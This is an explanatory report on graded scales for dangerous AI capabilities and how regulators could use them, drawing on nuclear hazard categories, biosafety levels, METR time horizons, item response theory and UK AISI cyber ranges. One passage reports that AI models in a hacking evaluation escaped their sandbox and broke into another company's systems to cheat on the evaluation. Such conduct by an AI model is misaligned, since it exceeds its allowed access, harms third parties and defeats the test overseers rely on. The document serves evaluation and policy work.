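# Graded scales for dangerous AI capabilities and their use in regulatory decisions

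## What a graded capability scale is and how it can support a decision

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that could materially help cause severe harm if somebody used or released the model without safeguards. Examples include breaking into computer networks, making biological weapons and automating AI research. Developers, independent evaluators and government institutes test models for these capabilities, and a graded scale sorts models into ordered levels based on the test evidence. Governments can attach duties to each level in advance. If officials can then establish which level a model has reached, they need not argue over each release from scratch.

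People wanted such a link before there was any agreed scale. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed that risk assessments should decide whether and how a developer deploys a model. The outcome could be unrestricted release, release with added safeguards, or no release. They did not say where the line for sufficiently dangerous capabilities should fall, and they conceded that their definition was too imprecise for regulators to use. As a first filter, they suggested the amount of computing used in training, a proxy that lawmakers later adopted. Researchers have since tried to be more precise, including by proposing an official AI hazard scale.

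### From a test to a duty

A test produces a score, and a rule turns the score into a capability level. A capability threshold is the level at which a duty begins. Suppose a company finishes a model, K, and an evaluator tests it on 50 exercises, each requiring it to break into a small simulated computer network. K succeeds in 31, a score of 62 percent. The evaluator's rulebook puts scores under 30 percent at level 1, scores from 30 to 59 at level 2, from 60 to 84 at level 3, and anything higher at level 4, so K is at level 3. The law sets its threshold at level 3, so the company must notify a regulator before release and limit access to vetted security firms. If K had broken into 29 networks, its score of 58 percent would have put it at level 2, and the company would have had neither duty.

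Evaluators can change that result considerably while keeping the same exercises. With more attempts, better instructions and a set of hacking tools, K might solve 44 of the 50 and reach level 4. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing time that testers use to get a model's best performance. Carter Musheno, writing in 2026 in the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) series *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, notes that performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, time and the user's expertise. A score therefore reflects both the model and the test setup, and a weak setup understates what a determined attacker could get from the same model.

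### Capability, propensity, safeguards and risk

K's score measures capability, which is what the model can do when someone sets it to the task. The exercises do not measure K's propensity, which is how often it would attack a network without being asked. A model can obediently help a criminal, and a different model can break rules while trying to be helpful. The two problems sometimes occur together. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Whether the models could attack a network and whether they would attack one outside the test were separate questions that needed separate tests.

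Safeguard strength is a separate property. A safeguard is a measure that keeps people from misusing a capability, such as a filter on requests. Testers might grade it by the hours a skilled team needs to find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the safeguard. Risk is the likelihood and size of harm. It depends on all of these and on the world outside the model, including who has access, what other resources they have, and how well their targets defend themselves. A level 3 model behind strong safeguards may carry less risk than a level 2 model that anyone can download and strip of its filters. So a capability level alone isn't enough to tell whether a model stays within a risk threshold, a limit of the form "no more than this chance of this many deaths".

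Testers get somewhat closer to measuring risk by measuring uplift, which is how much further a person gets with the model than with the other tools available to them. Musheno compares it to a ladder leading up to a gate. A criminal group, a trained biologist and a state each start with some rungs in place, such as money, expertise or materials, and AI adds others. The height of the gate represents how hard the harmful outcome is to reach, not how bad it would be, so severity would have to be estimated separately even with a perfect measure of how far someone can climb.

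The biological evidence that CSIS cites shows how much a study's findings depend on which levels of the scale it covers. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage procedure. These results are compatible, because writing a protocol is only one part of the work.

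### Ranks, differences and multiples

Scales differ in the arithmetic they support, as the psychologist S. S. Stevens set out systematically in 1946. An ordinal scale gives only ranks, as finishing places in a race show who beat whom but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal differences, so the rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same as the rise from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero point is set by convention. A ratio scale has a true zero, so 20 kilograms is twice as heavy as 10.

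Capability levels are ordinal, meaning that they give an order but not the distances between levels, unless someone does extra work to measure those distances. Percentage scores don't reliably measure differences in skill either, because exercises differ in difficulty. A model that scores 62 percent has solved twice as many exercises as one that scores 31 percent, but it isn't necessarily twice as skilled.

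An ordered scale is enough for a cut-off, because the regulator only needs to know which side of the line a model falls on, and with what confidence. Weighing harm against benefit also requires knowing how far apart the levels are. Suppose assessors think model A is equally likely to belong at level 1 or level 4, and are sure that model B belongs at level 3. Averaging the labels gives A 2.5 and B 3, so B looks worse. Renaming level 4 "level 10" keeps the levels in the same order but raises A's average to 5.5, so A now looks worse. The averages depend on the spacing between levels, which an ordinal scale does not define. Security specialists similarly object to treating severity scores for software flaws as quantities.

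An interval scale would make the averages comparable, because moving its zero or changing the size of its unit affects both models alike. Weighing harm against benefit also requires a common unit, usually a quantity with a true zero, such as deaths or money. The analyst multiplies the probability of each outcome by its size and adds the products. A regulator can apply a cut-off for years without being able to do this calculation, but needs at least a rough version of it to defend where the cut-off is set.

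### What an authority needs from a measurement

A measurement becomes a decision instrument when a rule or authority uses it to permit, restrict or require something. It must then meet standards that research results often don't have to meet.

First, the scale has to measure the capability it is named for. If K's training data included near-copies of the exercises, its 62 percent partly reflects memory. Repeated tests also have to agree. If K's true success rate is exactly 62 percent and evaluators draw 50 fresh exercises each time, chance alone will drop it to level 2 in about a third of the repeats. Using more exercises would reduce this variation but would not correct for memorisation, and a test can be perfectly repeatable while measuring the wrong thing.

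Different testers also have to agree. If one laboratory rates a model at level 2 and another rates it at level 4, the company will hire the first. The cut-off needs a reason that connects it to some consequence. If a regulator chose 60 percent only because it is a round number, it could not defend that choice against a company that scored 61. Affected parties need to be able to check the result and appeal it, with records that a second examiner can review. This is difficult for AI because developers can train on the exercises if they are published. One solution is to give an independent examiner confidential access.

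### Nuclear hazard categories

The US Department of Energy owns laboratories, weapons plants and waste sites that contractors run. The Department of Energy's *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2018) sets out how to sort the nuclear facilities among them:

| Category | Potential consequences | How a facility qualifies | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Significant beyond the site | Large reactor (20 megawatts or more), or the Department designates it | Approved safety basis before operation |
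| 2 | Significant on the site, beyond the immediate area | A release could give 1 rem at just under 300 metres, or an accidental chain reaction is possible | Approved safety basis before operation |
| 3 | Significant only locally | A release could give 10 rem at 30 metres | Approved safety basis, with simpler analysis allowed |
| Below 3 | Less than any of these | Inventory under the category 3 thresholds | Exempt from the safety-basis rules |

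A rem is a unit of radiation dose. The international guidance behind the original thresholds used 5 rem to the whole body as a worker's yearly limit. The safety basis is the documented analysis of a facility's hazards and the controls that address them. Under eCFR's *DOE approval of safety basis*, a contractor may not start up a new facility in categories 1 to 3 until the Department has approved its safety basis.

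The contractor assigns the category, as the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires. It divides the quantity of each radioactive substance on site (Q) by that substance's threshold quantity (TQ) and adds up the results:

Sum of ratios = Q₁/TQ₁ + Q₂/TQ₂ + … + Qₙ/TQₙ

A total of 1 or more puts the facility in the category whose thresholds the contractor used. The inputs, in curies or grams, are on a ratio scale, and the output is an ordinal category. A second, more detailed step can then move a facility up or down, for example if its material is in a form that would spread less easily than the thresholds assume. In this step, analysts must assume that each accident happens without preventive or mitigating controls. There are exceptions, such as material in sealed capsules that have passed specified tests, but in general a contractor cannot lower a facility's category by installing better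 alarms. This assessment of the hazard, which then guides the choice of safeguards, is similar to how a tester might measure an AI model's capability with its filters switched off.

The Department of Energy (2026) told Congress that final categorisations had moved two facilities at its Hanford site in Washington State below category 3, so the safety-basis rules no longer applied to them.

On paper, this scale is close to ideal for making decisions, because it uses a physical quantity, bases each cut-off on a dose and requires an authority to approve the result. Even so, measurements have not always agreed. The *Review of DOE Nuclear Facility Hazard Categorization Standards* (2021) by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that advises the Department, found three categorisation documents in use at once. For several common substances, a directive from the National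 Nuclear Security Administration, the Department's weapons agency, allowed two to three times as much material in a category 3 facility as the 2018 standard did.

A hypothetical facility holds 45 curies of plutonium-238 and 129,000 curies of cobalt-60. The 2018 thresholds for category 2 are 73.7 and 258,000 curies, so the ratios are 0.61 and 0.50, and their total of 1.11 puts the facility in category 2. Under the directive's thresholds of 176 and 781,000 curies, the total for the same contents is 0.42, so the facility drops to category 3 and qualifies for the simpler analysis.

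The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board also found that part of the reasoning behind a cut-off had been lost. The 1992 standard based its category 3 thresholds on the stricter of two limits, one on dose to the whole body and one on dose to single organs, but its text mentioned only the whole-body limit. Later documents were based on that text, so they left out organ doses and set looser thresholds for many substances.

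The Department of Energy (2023) disputed how much this mattered. It replied that it saw no evidence of systemic or immediate safety problems and that existing categories gave adequate protection, but it agreed to write a single updated standard into the rule. Most existing facilities would keep their categories. The change has been slow, and the Department listed three delayed deliverables in its response to the board's recommendations on nuclear safety rules. There has also been disagreement over who may change the scale. Commenters on an earlier rule change feared that the method could change without public comment, and the Department answered in *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020) that it would make future changes through rulemaking.

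### Biosafety levels

Laboratories that handle infectious material use four biosafety levels, which describe the safeguards themselves. At level 1, a laboratory needs a bench, a sink and standard good practice, according to NDSU's *Summary of Recommended Biosafety Levels for Infectious Agents*, a university copy of the US manual's table. Level 2 adds limited access, warning signs, precautions with sharp instruments and containment devices such as safety cabinets. For level 4, CSUSB's summary of the same title lists a separate building or isolated zone with its own air supply, sealed cabinets or pressurised suits, and a shower on the way out.

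A second scale, also with four steps, sorts microbes into risk groups by how severe a disease they cause, how it spreads and whether treatments exist. A microbe's risk group does not by itself determine which laboratory level it needs, because the risk also depends on the procedure and on the competence of the staff. The WHO made this point in a draft of its laboratory manual, saying that earlier editions had encouraged the misconception that every group 3 microbe belongs in a level 3 laboratory. Growing a large culture of a microbe and spraying it into the air is more dangerous than handling a weakened strain in a closed tube. AI also has two scales that should be kept separate, one for what the model can do and one for the protection around it.

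The numbers do not settle the matter, so people have to use judgment. Michigan Tech's *Biosafety Levels for Management of Biological Organisms* says the laboratory director has primary responsibility for assessing the risk and applying the level, with help from the institution's biosafety committee. The manual that describes the levels, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, has no legal force of its own. It describes itself as advisory but acknowledges that some may use it as regulation. Much of the compulsion comes through funding, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH) makes compliance with its own biosafety guidelines a condition of its grants.

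Those guidelines cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, and they require a committee to get NIH's approval before lowering containment. A replacement that NIH (2026) put out for comment in August would require federal approval only for first requests involving risk groups 3 and 4, and let committees decide for group 2. Under NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the investigator would make a first assessment and the committee an independent one, and members with a stake in the project could not vote. A committee that wants lower containment for a dangerous microbe would have to send NIH its reasoning and supporting data, such as evidence that a modified strain can no longer cause disease. Committees would also have to post their minutes online. Duties after an accident would depend on the level. Institutions would report every incident at levels 3 and 4 to NIH, but would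 handle many minor ones at levels 1 and 2 themselves.

This scheme relies much less on arithmetic and much more on judgement than the nuclear one, and two competent committees could well reach different answers about the same experiment. It compensates with second opinions and by defaulting to caution when data are lacking. Under the manual's table, a microbe closely related to one that needs level 4 stays at level 4 until data justify moving it. In the NIH draft, an agent's absence from the lists of riskier microbes does not put it in the lowest group, and a committee may not approve work on a novel, unclassified agent until NIH has set a containment level. Anderljung and colleagues recommended similar caution for AI when they advised regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models could have capabilities dangerous enough to warrant regulation.

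## How test results are turned into a capability level

K, the hypothetical model that broke into 31 of 50 simulated networks, got its capability level from its overall score. This method is crude because a model could score 62 percent by solving the easy tasks and failing the hard ones, or by solving some of each. Evaluators can do better if they know how hard each task is. They estimate difficulty from the test designers' judgement, the time people need to complete the task, the models' own results, or a rating of the skills the task requires.

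### Success curves

*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, a guide by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes the simplest method. Testers sort exercises into difficulty grades, have the model attempt each one several times and calculate its success rate in each grade. Plotting these rates against difficulty usually gives a curve that starts near 100 percent, drops in the middle and ends near zero. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a success rate the testers chose in advance, which is 10 percent in Irregular's example.

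Suppose K's 50 exercises fall into five grades of ten, and a second model, L, attempts them too:

| Difficulty grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K's success rate | 100% | 100% | 80% | 30% | 0% | 62% |
| L's success rate | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 62% |

K's curve crosses 10 percent between grades 4 and 5, so its level is 4. L has the same overall score but still succeeds half the time in the hardest grade, so its level is at least 5. L poses a greater risk of attacks on well-defended networks, but the overall scores don't show this difference.

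With a cut-off of 50 percent, K would drop to level 3. A straight line between the plotted points puts K's 10 percent crossing at 4.67, but the decimals mean little because the grades are only ordinal.

Irregular concedes that a single number loses information but defends using one because many decisions require it. It then uses the levels to determine whether a model poses a particular risk. An attacker can usually reach the same goal through several combinations of capabilities, each with its own minimum levels, and a model poses the risk if it meets the minimums for any one combination. For example, a model that can only write deceptive emails could not attack a large company's network by itself, but it would be much more worrying if it could also exploit software flaws and move from one machine to the next.

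### Time horizons

Designers' grades are hard to compare, since one company's grade 4 may be another's grade 3. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, uses a measure that outsiders can interpret, based on how long tasks take a person. Kwa and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. This measures the task's difficulty, not how long the model runs. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

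METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It sets each task's length at the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours make a two-hour task. The professionals start without background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable measurement for 29 percent of its 228 tasks and relied on an expert's estimate for those.

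The model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to the passes and failures:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of length multiplies the odds of success by e to the power −b, which is about 0.55 when b is 0.6. If h is 60 minutes, the model's odds are even on a one-hour task (a 50 percent chance), 0.55 to 1 on a two-hour task (35 percent) and 0.30 to 1 on a four-hour task (23 percent).

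To find the horizon at some other success rate, an analyst turns the formula around:

t = h × 2^(−ln(p / (1 − p)) / b)

At 80 percent, the odds are 4 to 1 and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the analyst halves 60 minutes 2.31 times and gets about 12 minutes. (METR writes the curve with natural logarithms, in which the same slope is about 0.87 instead of 0.6.) The table shows this model, M, beside a hypothetical rival, N, with a shorter 50 percent horizon and a steeper curve:

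| Chosen success rate | M (h = 60 minutes, b = 0.6) | N (h = 45 minutes, b = 1.2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 18 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 80% | 12 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 50% | 1 hour | 45 minutes |
| 10% | 12.7 hours | 2.7 hours |

M is the same model in every row, but its horizon at 10 percent is 63 times its horizon at 80 percent. If a law attached duties to models with a horizon of eight hours or more, M would be well below the threshold at 50 percent and well above it at 10 percent. The ranking also changes, with N ahead of M at 80 percent but behind it at 50 percent.

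The reversal in the ranking may matter less in practice. In March, METR (2026) tested alternative curves, and the one that best predicted results on unseen tasks used a single slope for all models. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis also supported a shared slope. If all models share a slope, their curves never cross, so the ranking is the same at every success rate. A model's position relative to a fixed cut-off still depends on the success rate chosen.

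METR reports time horizons at 50 and 80 percent success rates. It does not report one at 99 percent because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. For dangerous capabilities, there is a case for using a success rate well below 50 percent, since an attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, twenty attempts give an 88 percent chance of at least one success.

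Repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the mixed group. A 10 percent success rate can therefore describe a model that reliably solves one task in ten, or one that solves each task in about one attempt in ten. An attacker with time to retry would get much more from the second model.

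### How precise the horizons are

METR calculates a confidence interval by resampling. It repeatedly draws a random selection of task families (groups of similar tasks), then of tasks within them, then of attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. The spread of the resulting estimates gives the interval. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who had recently joined METR, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Any cut-off from one working day to one working week would fall inside that range.

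The interval was so wide because Opus 4.6 could already do most of the tasks. METR (2026) had raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January, but none was longer than 30 hours, so there was little data on how long a task must be before the model usually fails. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any choice of statistical method. When it left out the public tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, and nearly all of the drop came from five machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop reflects how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

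The shape of the fitted curve also affects the measured horizon, sometimes perversely. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, which was better than its actual performance. Its 80 percent horizon almost doubled, as one would expect of a better model, but its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A steep logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so even a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50 percent at a longer task length.

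The human times used to measure task length are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of the expert figures within a factor of four. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting the attempts in which people failed, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

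In the same analysis, the doubling time (how long the best models' horizon takes to double) changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. This is unsurprising, because if every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, and the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same. So METR's data are much better evidence of how fast horizons are growing than of whether a given model is above or below eight hours, which is what a regulator with a fixed threshold needs to know.

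The 80 percent figures are also disputed. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, estimates that they are about ten times too high because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and the hard ones lower average success more than the easy ones raise it. METR's own alternative curves mostly raised the 80 percent horizon, by up to a factor of two. Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon by average success over all tasks of a given length. That definition seems more useful for a rule, but the rule would have to specify it.

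In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. On 20 November it published new results from a suite with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with about 196 days in METR's January estimate for the whole period since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

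The week-long figure does not apply to all kinds of work. METR also added open-ended tasks, where success depends on judgement and a program cannot check it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two of the results. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A threshold for automating AI research would have to specify which of these kinds of work it covers, because the same model could be far above the threshold on one kind and below it on another.

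### Item response theory

The time people take to do a task is a rough guide to how hard it is for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the models' own results and compared it with the human times. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

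To estimate difficulty this way, they used item response theory, which educational testers developed partly so that they could compare students who had answered different questions. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes it as a family of models that link a trait nobody can observe directly, such as knowledge, to the answers people give. In the two-parameter version, the chance that model j solves task i is

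P = 1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ(θⱼ − dᵢ)))

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is the task's difficulty and aᵢ is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. If ability is one unit above difficulty, a task with a discrimination of 1 gives a 73 percent chance of success, and a task with a discrimination of 3 gives 95 percent. If ability is one unit below, the chances are 27 and 5 percent. This is the time-horizon formula with the logarithm of human time replaced by an estimated difficulty, and with a slope that belongs to the task instead of the model. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that together make the observed results most likely.

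This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose every discrimination is 1. Model B scores 73 percent on an old test and 27 percent on a new one, so the new test is two units harder. Model A takes only the old test and scores 50 percent, so A is one unit below B. Model C takes only the new test and also scores 50 percent, so C is one unit above B and two above A.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built its Epoch Capabilities Index on this principle. Epoch AI explains that models typically max out a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) within one to three years, so no single benchmark covers both old and new models. The index combines many benchmarks, using a logistic curve for each one to relate a model's index value to its expected score. GPT-5 mini at its medium setting, with an index value of about 142, scored 78 percent on a set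 of mock competition problems in mathematics and 19 percent on FrontierMath, a much harder set.

The value of 142 has no meaning outside the index, and Epoch AI calls it an abstract number. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the discriminations, would leave the formula's predictions unchanged. So the index is at best an interval scale. An index of general capability also can't measure what a model can do in one dangerous field. Two models with a value of 142 could differ greatly in their knowledge of virology.

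The US government already uses a related method. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with publicly available weights, and estimated its overall capability with a method inspired by item response theory. Every 200 points on the resulting scale triple the odds of solving a given task. A model with a 50 percent chance of solving a task would have a 75 percent chance after gaining 200 points and 90 percent after gaining 400. The odds can triple for every task only if all tasks have the same discrimination, and Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) does describe the statistical model as the one-parameter version, which leaves discrimination out.

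CAISI summarised the result by saying that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, which is easier to understand than a number of points. Its later assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, also has an appendix on item response theory. In that assessment, CAISI reports cyber capabilities and safeguards separately from overall capability. CAISI uses the scale to compare models, which is much less demanding than using it to decide whether a company may release one.

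Item response theory can also reduce the number of questions a test needs. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applied it to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, which 192 language models had answered. A well-chosen 1 to 3 percent of the questions was enough to predict how a model would do on the full set. But the standard software was built for exams with many students and few questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks usually have few models and many questions, and that the models' abilities may bunch together. Also, when every model fails a task, the results put no upper limit on its difficulty. This is a problem for regulators because a future threshold would probably depend on tasks that no model can do yet.

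### Scales of what a task demands

Evaluators can avoid that gap by rating tasks before any model attempts them. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) provides 18 rubrics, each describing increasing levels of one kind of demand. They cover abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and modelling other minds, and knowledge of fields such as the natural and social sciences. A language model, GPT-4o, rates each task from 0 to 5 on each rubric, according to *Scales++* (2025), a later paper that reuses the method. An exercise in breaking into a network might get a 4 for logical reasoning and a 0 for spatial reasoning.

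Testers can then draw a success curve for each kind of demand. Together, the curves form a profile, which might show that a model can handle level 4 reasoning but only level 2 spatial problems. The levels do not depend on which models or people took the test, so adding a new model leaves the old ratings unchanged. Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict whether a model would succeed on individual new tasks, including tasks from benchmarks not used to train the predictor, and reported high accuracy.

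If this works for dangerous tasks, an authority could describe the demands of a task such as a particular stage of weapons production and estimate whether a model could meet them without having it attempt the task. It is very uncertain whether this would work, partly because the dimensions in *Scales++* are general. None is specific to hacking or laboratory work, so somebody would have to write and test new rubrics. A language model also produces the ratings, and if it misjudges what makes a task hard, it would misplace every model that attempts that task.

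### What each method assumes, and the scale it yields

| Method | Where difficulty comes from | What has to be true | Kind of scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success curve | Test designers' judgement | Higher grades are harder for every model | Ordinal |
| Time horizon | Human working time | Tasks that take people longer are harder for AI | Ratio for time, ordinal for skill |
| Item response theory | Models' own results | A single ability explains the results | Interval, if the model fits |
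| Demand levels | Ratings against written rubrics | The rater applies the rubrics correctly | Ordinal, unless someone shows that the steps are equal |

The time horizon is the easiest measure to misread. A model with a four-hour horizon isn't twice as capable as one with a two-hour horizon. Successive doublings also don't represent equal gains in skill, given the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found.

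The case for equal steps is strongest for scales built with item response theory. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab explains why for the one-parameter version, called the Rasch model. Under the Rasch model, the gap between two AI models is the same whichever tasks are used to compare them, because task difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds of success. Evaluators can check whether real results fit this pattern. If one AI model is better at attacking websites and another is better at attacking industrial control systems, no single ability can explain both results, and the evaluators need two scales. The textbook cautions that passing such a check does not show that the test measures what it is supposed to.

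Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure gives equal steps of AI capability. He says benchmark scores, horizons and indices are all related to capability, but each may stretch or squash it in ways nobody can see. His point holds even for CAISI's scale, where 200 points always represent a threefold change in the odds of success on its test tasks, because that change could make a large difference to what someone can do with the model, or almost none.

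His objection matters little for a single cut-off, which only needs scores to be in the right order, but it matters more for claims about speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before. The true acceleration is smaller than that if a point near the top of the index represents less of a gain than a point lower down, and larger if it represents more.

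## Graded tests now in use for dangerous capabilities and behaviours

Cybersecurity has the most developed graded tests, because a program can check whether an attack on a simulated network worked, and a successful attack does no harm. Testers in biology cannot let someone finish making a pathogen to measure how much a model helped, so they grade written answers or practical work with safer materials. Each field uses its own units, so a model's result in one field can't be converted into a result in another, even where testers use the same words for their grades, such as "expert".

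### Cyber tasks graded by skill

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before and after release, has measured cyber capabilities since 2023. It started by questioning chatbots and moved on to short, self-contained tasks. In a typical one, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. AISI sorts the tasks into four tiers by the experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the breakdown for the 70 tasks it uses to compare models over time:

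| Tier | Who could typically solve the tasks | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with more than 10 years | 8 |

A model gets five attempts at each task, and AISI reports its average success rate in each tier. These rates provide the data for a success curve, though AISI does not combine them into a single level.

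No model could complete an expert cyber task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a later comparison on expert tasks, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent, Mythos Preview 68.6, GPT-5.4 52.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6. GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview is weak evidence that it is the better model, because the lead is smaller than the difference between AISI's two figures for Mythos Preview. There is much stronger evidence that both are better than the other two models.

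The tiers have two weaknesses as a basis for rules. First, their definitions have changed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an apprentice as someone with less than one year of experience, while the later breakdown uses one to three years. Second, the best models can now solve nearly all the tasks. AISI estimates that six tasks in the suite would take a human expert more than eight hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and always solved the sixth once AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

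AISI keeps that limit low because, without it, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit makes models comparable across years, but the published figures therefore understate what an attacker with a normal budget could achieve. A regulator would need results without the limit, which this suite can no longer usefully grade. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the US research organisation RAND, also concludes that capture-the-flag tasks may be close to saturation, and calls for tests with active defenders.

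The tiers are still useful for comparing models with each other. GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well in all four tiers as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI used this result and those from simulated networks to estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Defenders therefore have roughly that long before a frontier capability becomes available without safeguards.

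### Simulated networks

Real attacks chain dozens of steps, and someone who can do each step separately may still lose track of the overall attack. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. The best known, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines on four subnetworks and a chain of 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the chain. A model's grade is the number of steps it completes.

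In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 16. Mythos Preview's main advantage was that it sometimes finished. Its three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the seven unfinished runs averaged only about 18, not far ahead of Opus 4.6.

A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to rank models by how often they finish. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate is 26 to 88 percent for six successes in ten, and 7 to 65 percent for three in ten. The newer version's results on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, are better evidence that it had improved. It finished that range in three of ten attempts, and no model had finished it before.

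The earlier version had failed on Cooling Tower, but AISI cautioned against reading this as weakness at attacking industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. When a test grades models by steps in a fixed chain, one obstacle can hide a model's ability at everything beyond it. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. The step count alone can't show whether a model in that position lacks a hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan, which would need different remedies. The count is also only ordinal, because the steps may differ in difficulty.

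Results also depend on how much is spent on each run. Models were still making progress when they reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per run. At advertised prices, a run of that length cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek's weaker model about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.6.

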